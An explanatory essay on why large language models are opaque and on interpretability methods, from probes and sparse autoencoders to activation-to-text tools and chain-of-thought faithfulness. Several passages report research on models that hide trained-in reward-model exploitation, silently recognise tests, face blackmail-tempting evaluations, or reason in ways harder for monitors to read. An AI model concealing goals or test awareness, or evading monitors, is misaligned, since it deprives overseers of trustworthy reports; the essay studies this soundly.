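# Why large language models are called black boxes, and whether their opacity is a barrier to high-stakes use

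## What does it mean to call a language model a black box?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions, so that it answers questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Hospitals, banks, law firms and government offices have started using them, and people in each of these places have complained that nobody can say with much confidence why a model gave the answer it did.

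People who complain that a language model is opaque usually call it a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose internal workings are hidden or beyond understanding. The term comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and living things (*The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, 2024). In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) credit the legal scholar Frank Pasquale with popularising the term for algorithms in 2015. They find the same worry as early as 1974, when the computer scientist John McCarthy called opacity the "disease" of AI systems.

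Calling a language model a black box can mean that its workings are hidden or that they can't be understood, and much confusion comes from treating these as the same complaint. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term for a kind of access, in which an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The developer can end this kind of opacity by handing over the model's files. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder are mostly concerned with complexity, which makes a system equally opaque to all users, whatever files they have.

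### How a model turns a prompt into text

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Nearly all current models use a layer design called the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central step is attention, which lets the numbers for one token take in information from other tokens. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

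$$\mathbf{Z} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\mathbf{V}$$

The model makes Q, K and V, three versions of the token lists, by multiplying the lists by a different table of weights for each. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each token is to each other token (in chat models, only earlier tokens count). Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the lists being compared, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output Z is a blend of the V lists in those shares. For example, in "the bank refused the loan because it was too large", the numbers for "it" can draw heavily on those for "loan".

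After attention, each layer runs the lists through simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum (Stein and Raidl 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). The weights are set during training rather than chosen by hand. They start at random values. Training measures how far the network's predictions miss the training text, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these two steps an enormous number of times.

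The model uses the output of its last layer to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Suppose a bank employee pastes in a loan application and asks for a one-word recommendation, and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "decline" at 3, "approve" at 2 and "refer" at 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives "decline" a probability of about 71%, "approve" 26% and "refer" 3.5%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

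So if the same application were submitted four times, the model would on average answer "approve" once. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax step. At a temperature of one half, the probability of "decline" rises to 88%.

### A complete record and no reason

An engineer who has the weights can record every product and sum in each layer, the final probabilities, and the random draw. Rerunning the model with the same draw gives the same text, apart from small differences caused by hardware. Randomness makes a model's answers vary, which matters a lot to a loan applicant, but it doesn't make the model opaque.

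The full record of a language model's computation is very long. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, and a person checking one every second would need more than 6,000 years to finish a single token. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). The philosopher Paul Humphreys described this sort of problem in 2004, when he called computer simulations opaque because people cannot inspect most of their steps.

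The length of the calculation is only part of the problem. After 6,000 years, the checker would have confirmed that the arithmetic was right, but she still wouldn't know whether the applicant's income, postcode or wording tipped the answer towards "decline". Older benefits software can contain thousands of interacting rules, more than anyone can hold in mind, but a person wrote each rule and another person can read it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, as a "glass-box" system. Training set that tool's numbers too, but each number belongs to a named variable, so an auditor can see what pushes a score up. A language model's weights have no such labels, and a single weight usually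 contributes to many unrelated computations.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, as summarised by Doboszewski and Elder, distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, and how a particular run went on particular hardware with particular data. An engineer who downloads a language model can know the code and the run more or less completely, but does not know how the trained network works as a whole.

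The same gap exists in training. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) uses two terms from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard: inference opacity, which means that experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, and training opacity, which means that they cannot say how the training data produced the model's weights. Stein and Raidl stress that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand it, because the outcome depends on the random starting values, how each update affects later ones, and the data. Amazon had a practical problem of this kind with an experimental hiring tool, a narrower system than a language model. The tool learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports, and there was no single rule an auditor could have found and deleted.

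### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its causes, and much of the later literature starts from her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises three causes. A company or state may keep a system's workings secret. The observer may lack the specialist skill of reading code. Or the system may be opaque through complexity at scale, because it optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once and human reasoning doesn't work that way.

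COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque almost entirely because it is secret. It is a fairly simple statistical model. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if trade-secret law didn't prevent them. Disclosure would largely remove this kind of opacity.

Language models are opaque for several reasons at once. When customers can reach a model only through a chat window or a paid programming interface, the developer keeps the weights secret, and usually much else. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* lists the training data, the design and fine-tuning choices, and the safeguards around the finished product. An outside auditor cannot study the filters on inputs and outputs separately from the model, so a hospital that gets a refusal may be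 unable to tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Lack of expertise matters less here than one might expect, because an expert can inspect little more than a nurse can. The model's complexity is a further obstacle, one that the developer's own engineers face every day despite having full access.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are less secret than closed ones. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes them as disclosing their architecture and weights and, in some cases, their training data. The data often remains secret, though, and a company that builds a product on an open-weight model can still hide its own instructions and filters. Expertise matters much more once the weights are available, because few people can examine them. Publishing the weights also doesn't make the model any less complex. *Tracing the Data Trail* contrasts open-weight models with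 closed ones, which it calls black boxes. That contrast is fair as a remark about access, but downloading the weights doesn't show why the model produces a particular output.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that language models are opaque both "in practice", because there is too much to go through, and "in principle", because no user or developer is in a position to understand them. The second claim looks too strong as worded, because one of the grounds they allow for it is mathematics that is not yet known, and that could change. Their argument does support the claim that nobody, including developers, can understand the models now.

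The causes also call for different remedies. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes opacity intrinsic to the model from accidental opacity, which comes from poor interfaces, thin documentation or secrecy. It argues that institutions should reduce accidental opacity but can only manage the intrinsic kind. Besold and Uckelman were more hopeful in 2018. They thought that systems able to explain themselves could address both complexity and users' lack of expertise, but that secrecy would be harder to address.

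### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Three terms recur in this literature. Transparency means giving a person usable information about a system, from its training data to the reasons for one output. It depends on who that person is, so publishing a model's weights provides transparency to an engineer but not to a loan applicant. Interpretability means understanding the model's internal computation. Explainability is the ability to give someone understandable reasons for an output. Those reasons need not come from the internal computation, so a system can be explainable in a sense without being interpretable at all.

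Authors don't keep to these meanings. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, although papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that some writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while others keep "interpretability" for models simple enough to understand directly. They then use "mechanistic interpretability" for research on language models, which are too complex to understand directly. Rystrøm and colleagues, who write about government, use "transparency" to mean that the public can scrutinise the logic of decisions, and "explainability" to mean that officials can give reasons to the people affected. A finding that explainability is "lacking" may therefore refer to different things in different papers.

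Transparency can also apply at the level of the model, the interface or governance. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Tracing the internal computations behind that answer would be transparency at the model level. A link to the relevant labour law next to the answer would be transparency at the interface level, and it would have helped the business owner even if nobody ever understood the weights. The governance level covers what institutions document, audit and answer for, such as who tested the chatbot on city law before launch and who is responsible for its mistakes. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to governance, because the city relied on an outside company's general-purpose model without doing enough testing of its own.

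A use is high-stakes when an error can harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. Advice about workers' tips qualifies, because bad advice can deprive a worker of wages and expose an employer to a lawsuit. The stakes depend on the use, since the same model may write a birthday poem or summarise a patient's record. In medicine, Hatherley and colleagues, following the philosopher Maya Krishnan, list three worries about opacity: clinicians may have no justification for accepting an output they cannot understand, they may miss bias in it, and they may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

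Much of the evidence on whether opacity holds back high-stakes use comes from "surveys", which can mean either literature reviews or questionnaires. A literature review, such as the one by Atakishiyev and colleagues, examines published papers, while a questionnaire collects people's accounts of what they think or do. A review can include a count of how many authors call opacity a barrier, but that count isn't evidence that any hospital turned a model down for that reason. Researchers also don't always study the system they warn about. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31% used a different type of system to motivate the work from the one they studied, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system studied could support.

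### The objection to the metaphor

Some scholars think "black box" is a bad name. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) warns that talk of opening the box distracts from the people outside it and from how the box came to be. Longo and Kudina find two assumptions in the metaphor. The first is that whatever matters politically is hidden inside the system, so the remedy is access. The second is that the system is a separate thing that acts on people from outside. They compare the first assumption to the mistake of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. They argue that publishing a system's code may not help the public understand it, while gig workers have learned to game ride-share pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm.

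The black box metaphor is a poor guide to who is responsible, though it is a better description of what an engineer faces on opening the file of weights. MyCity went wrong at least as much because of a city's decisions as because of a model's weights, and two of Burrell's causes of opacity, company secrecy and readers' lack of expertise, lie outside the model. The drivers could learn from thousands of rides, but a defendant gets one sentence and a patient may get one diagnosis, with no chance to experiment. They can sensibly ask why the system produced this output in their case, and studying how other people cope with the system won't answer that question.

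## Why can the builders of a model not read its reasons from its weights?

Programmers typed rules, such as an income limit, into older loan software. The developers of a language model instead design a training process, and the mechanisms inside the model come out of that process, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains. Training only reduces the model's error, which is the same whether or not a person could follow the resulting calculation. It therefore produces a computation that works, but no description of how it works. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduces its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

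Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared understanding a model to turning a binary, the form of a program that a computer runs, back into source code that people can read (quoted by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The comparison makes the job sound easier than it is, because almost every binary once had source code, while a language model never did.

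The calculation is also enormous, at about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token. A "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, performs roughly 16 billion operations per token if it has 8 billion weights (small by current standards), and about 8 trillion for a 500-token answer. Size alone doesn't explain the opacity, though. Weather forecasts also take trillions of operations, but a meteorologist can stop the program halfway and find the number that represents the air pressure over Lisbon. Stopping a language model halfway gives a developer several thousand numbers for each token, with no key to what they represent.

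Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt. Most attempts to explain a particular answer start from the activations because they record what the model computed for that prompt.

### Many features in few numbers

In this field, a feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is in French" or "the writer missed a payment". Models would be easier for researchers to interpret if each neuron represented one feature, but early work on image models found that some neurons respond to more than one thing. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

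One explanation is distributed representation, in which a feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a model stores "cat" as the list [0.8, 0, 0.35], which is a direction in the space of possible activations. No single neuron represents "cat", and the two that contribute to it may also contribute to other features.

Distributed representation alone would be manageable. If three neurons held three features in directions at right angles to each other, anyone who knew the directions could read each feature exactly. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other.

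The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Let A be "missed payment", B "in French" and C "asks for a refund", and store them as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\quad B=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\quad C=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying the activation by a feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. If the text mentions only a missed payment, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference, but the method stops working well once several features are active together.

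| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In a letter in French about a missed payment, both features register at half strength. If the letter also asks for a refund, the three arrows cancel out and the activation is the same as for a blank page. Looking at individual neurons doesn't help either, because the first neuron's value is 1 for a missed payment and −0.5 for either French or a refund request, so it doesn't distinguish the last two.

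Packing features this way works well when they rarely occur together, which is true of most features of text. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other and interfere only slightly. Researchers face a harder problem than the one above because they don't know the directions or even how many there are.

For several years, many researchers thought superposition was the main reason single neurons made so little sense. A 2023 Anthropic study of a small model scored how well a person could interpret each neuron, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped introduce the idea of superposition, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are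 Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the company Goodfire, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. About 90% of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained mysterious. He argues that many neurons look like arbitrary mixtures only because they branch out during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

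Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how weak a response he counts and what he regards as one job. testingthewaters expects at least some of the Goodfire work to carry over to the leading labs' closed models, but notes that nobody outside those labs can tell how much. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to study neurons directly, without untangling them first. That would be a big improvement, but it would still leave a lot to do, because a model with 8 billion weights typically has several hundred thousand neurons, and knowing what each one detects doesn't show which combination of them tipped a loan application towards "decline".

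### Probes

A probe tests for one feature that the researcher chooses in advance. To build a probe for missed payments, she might collect a thousand prompts that mention a missed payment and a thousand that don't, run the model on all of them, and save the activations from one layer. She then fits a direction **w** and a constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The probe classifies a new prompt with activation **h** as mentioning a missed payment if **w** · **h** + *b* is above zero.

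Probes take little compute and can be accurate, but a positive reading shows only that the information is present at that layer. The model may not use it. To find out, researchers can push the activations along the direction and see what changes, which is called steering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies steering to evaluation awareness, meaning signs inside a model that it has recognised a test as a test. The researchers subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt announcing a test, and used the difference as the direction. Adding it to the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, at about a tenth of their usual size, increased the signs of awareness in all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it reduced them.

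That is decent evidence that the direction has to do with test awareness. But it doesn't explain the rest of the model's activity, and a probe doesn't measure how much it leaves out. Probes can also stop working if developers train against them. Astral Codex Ten explains that if training penalises a model whenever the "cat" probe fires, the weights may change so that "cat" ends up in another direction, where the probe can't detect it.

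The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method from 2026, reads out many concepts from a model's middle layers without a separate probe for each. A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Vienna might compute "Austria" on the way to "euro", and a good lens would pick up "Austria" even though the answer never mentions it. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each of the model's internal numbers (activations) would change later ones, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy tables. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, fit a table to each cluster, and learn weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Their version found these intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, though they ask readers to treat the work like a preliminary result shared at a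 lab meeting.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in the hope of finding its features without having to guess them. It turns each activation **h** into a much longer list **f** of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

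ReLU is the threshold from the earlier example, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of the table W_d is the direction of one candidate feature. Training adjusts both tables, and the constants **b**, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared term measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The sum adds up the strengths of all the features, so minimising it pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few active for each token. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. In the two-dimensional example, a successful autoencoder would find three features, pointing along A, B and C. Somebody then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

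Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild stays unexplained, and this can be a lot. In a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with the rebuilt ones usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that papers often reported this loss on a scale that made it look small.

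In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a practical test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the misbehavior. The sparse autoencoder, trained on generic text, revealed features for individual biases, including the chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. It did not reliably help the agent in any version of the test. Earlier researchers had more success with an autoencoder trained on the made-up documents, but that approach would be of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to look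 for.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made the method a lower priority, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features still doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, researchers try to trace circuits, which are sets of features and connections that together produce a behaviour. They choose a behaviour, find the features active during it, estimate how strongly each one affects later features and the output, and discard the weak connections. They then test the proposed circuit by turning a feature down. If the answer changes as they expected from the circuit, the feature probably helps cause the answer and isn't just active at the same time.

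Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got every one right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to the model's attention scores, which it computes by multiplying queries (Q) by keys (K). Features for "harm" on the key side and a feature for refusal on the query side together lowered the score of the correct option, so the model took in less information from it. Turning down the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

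The intervention recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy, which is impressive for one feature. But the figure measures one narrow effect, so it doesn't mean that anyone understands 87% of what the model does with such a question. The study also doesn't explain how the model got the right answers in the first place.

Less tidy behaviours are harder to trace. Features found by sparse autoencoders usually combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own threshold or curve. A complete circuit can therefore be too big to use, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* in 2024. They trained simpler substitutes for parts of the model and traced circuits through those. The resulting circuits describe the substitutes, so they are true of the model only as far as the substitutes are accurate.

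### Turning activations into text

The newest tools skip the list of features and describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, from May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training improves both copies together by reducing the average error:

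$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here *z* is the description, AR is the copy that rebuilds the activation, and the average is over many activations and descriptions. Researchers have no correct descriptions to compare these against, so they can't grade the descriptions directly. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* instead counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

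That formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began to produce garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that led up to each activation.

Success is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the tool does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. So 20–40% of the variation at a single layer is still unexplained. The descriptions also cover what the activation contains at that layer much more than how earlier layers produced it.

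The tool has still been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and circuit tracing, a separate method, supported this.

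The team also looked for cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. They counted the model as aware in a conversation if the tool's description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations met this standard, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. The true rate may be higher or lower. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

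The most serious weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements at what the researchers call a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. It gets broad themes right more often than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. A researcher can check statements about the prompt by reading the prompt, but she can't do that for statements about what the model was going to do, which are usually the ones she cares about.

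Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and converting it back into an activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was already preparing to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. That is far too often to be chance, so the description had captured something real, but a tool that had to establish why a patient got one diagnosis and not another would need to be more reliable.

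### How much understanding is enough?

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. He suggested that developers who could look inside a model might systematically block jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

Interpretability teams have since become more modest. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress, as Nanda and Smith (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one of the cases that had influenced him was Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. For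 years its main goal had been to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

Developers watch for trouble mainly by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Translating activations into text is proving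 feasible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used the method in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But according to Lindsey, tools that inspect activations aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Complete understanding may still be possible. Two teams found the work slow and had more pressing things to do, and Cammarata thinks the prospects are much better than most people believed. The better argument for pessimism is that an explanation is useful only if it is far shorter than the calculation it explains, and nobody knows whether a short, accurate account of 16 billion operations exists. One probably does if a model's answers depend on a few thousand general mechanisms. But if they depend on millions of small patterns learned from the training text, even a correct and complete account might be too long for anyone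 to read.

Partial understanding is often enough to tell whether a model contains some particular thing. The researchers who traced the Russian answers to bad data didn't need to know how the model does arithmetic. If a model puts a security hole in a program, its developers want to know whether it did so by mistake or deliberately, and a few well-tested features could settle that. A monitor that catches only some of the bad behaviour that other checks miss is still worth running, as long as nobody drops the other checks because of it.

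It's much harder to show that a model doesn't use a piece of information than to show that it does. A bank may have to show that applicants' postcodes never influence its model's recommendations. A tool that accounts for 60–80% of the variation in one layer can't establish that, because the influence may lie in the remainder, and a small part of an activation can decide an answer. A better test is to change the postcodes on thousands of applications and see whether the recommendations change. The bank can do this without examining the model's internals, though the result holds only for applications like the ones it tried. For a single refusal, a skilled researcher with the weights could probably find some of the features that pushed the model towards "decline" and confirm their effect by altering them, but she couldn't promise the applicant that she had found them all.

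## Does a model's explanation of its answer show how it reached it?

A model's explanation of its answer can be correct and still omit a deciding factor. Suppose a bank's model recommends declining a loan, and the explanation it gives an employee is that the applicant's debts are high for her income. This is true, and most loan officers would accept it, but the model would have recommended approval if she had lived in a different postcode.

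Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. It is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output, plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing, and truthful if it agrees with the facts. The loan explanation is plausible and truthful but not faithful.

Language models learn from human writing that includes many justifications, so they can usually produce a plausible one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models had to explain another program's actions, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and a Gemini model justified 19, though 20 cases are too few to rank the models, all of which are now old. They presented the mistakes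 as, for example, caution about costs or a way to smooth out demand. The power levels and forecasts they quoted were correct, so a reader who checked every number would have found nothing wrong.

### Scoring the words in a prompt

One alternative to asking the model for an explanation is to change the prompt and see how the output changes. Feature attribution does this systematically and scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the output. A "feature" here is a piece of the input, such as a word or an income figure, not a pattern inside the model. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need no access to the model's weights. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) describes them as treating the model as a black box.

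LIME, from 2016, makes many copies of a prompt with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that approximates the results:

$$f(z)\approx w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here *f* is the model's output, such as the probability of "decline", *z*ᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the word's score. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Since the copies are random, running LIME twice on the same prompt can give different scores, a weakness noted by Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026).

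SHAP, from 2017, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among players who earned it together. The players are now words and the payout is the model's output. If *N* is the set of all *n* words and *v*(*S*) is the output when the prompt contains only the words in *S*, the score of word *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

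The part in square brackets is the difference made by adding word *i* to a given set of other words. The fraction averages these differences over every order in which the words could be added.

Say that only two words in a loan application matter, "unemployed" and "overdue", and that the probability of "decline" depends on them like this:

| Words kept | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
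| "unemployed" only | 50% |
| "overdue" only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

If "unemployed" is added first, it contributes 30 percentage points (from 20% to 50%). If it is added after "overdue", it contributes 50 (from 40% to 90%). Its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. "Overdue" contributes 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values add up to 70 points, the full rise from 20% to 90%.

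On their own, though, the words add only 30 and 20 points. The model adds the other 20 only when both words are present, and the Shapley values split them equally. Someone who sees only the scores of 40 and 30 can't tell that the model treats the two words together as worse than their separate effects combined, which may be what the applicant most needs to know.

Two words required four runs of the model, because each word can be included or left out. Every extra word doubles the number of runs, so *n* words require 2ⁿ. At a thousand runs a second, 20 words would take about 17 minutes, 30 words about 12 days and 40 words about 35 years. A one-page loan application has several hundred words. In practice, software samples some combinations or scores whole sentences instead of words, so the published scores are estimates.

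Both methods suit a system that returns one number, such as a credit score. A language model may write 500 tokens, each with its own probabilities. Scoring each word of a 300-word prompt for its effect on each output token gives 150,000 scores, too many for anyone to read. Each token also depends on the ones before it. If the model writes "her income is unstable" and then "decline", the scores for "decline" may fall mostly on the model's own sentence, and the analyst then has to work out what led to that sentence. The analyst could instead score the answer as a whole, but would then have to decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

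LIME and SHAP scores show which inputs had the most influence but not the associations the model has learned, as Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. A high score for "Lagos" in a patient's record might mean that the model associates the city with malaria, or that it has learned a prejudice.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, which can't have influenced the answer. The model uses the chain of thought as input when it computes each later token, so the chain of thought can be part of what causes the answer.

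The written reasoning may not be the whole cause of the answer, however, because the model's layers also do computation that never appears in the text and can contribute to the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this by giving models meaningless filler tokens, which provide room for more computation but contain no reasoning. With these tokens, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 51.0% to 61.7%. Several other frontier models also improved, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

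Asking people to rate a chain of thought, or comparing it with human-written reasons, measures its plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to intervene, usually by planting a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

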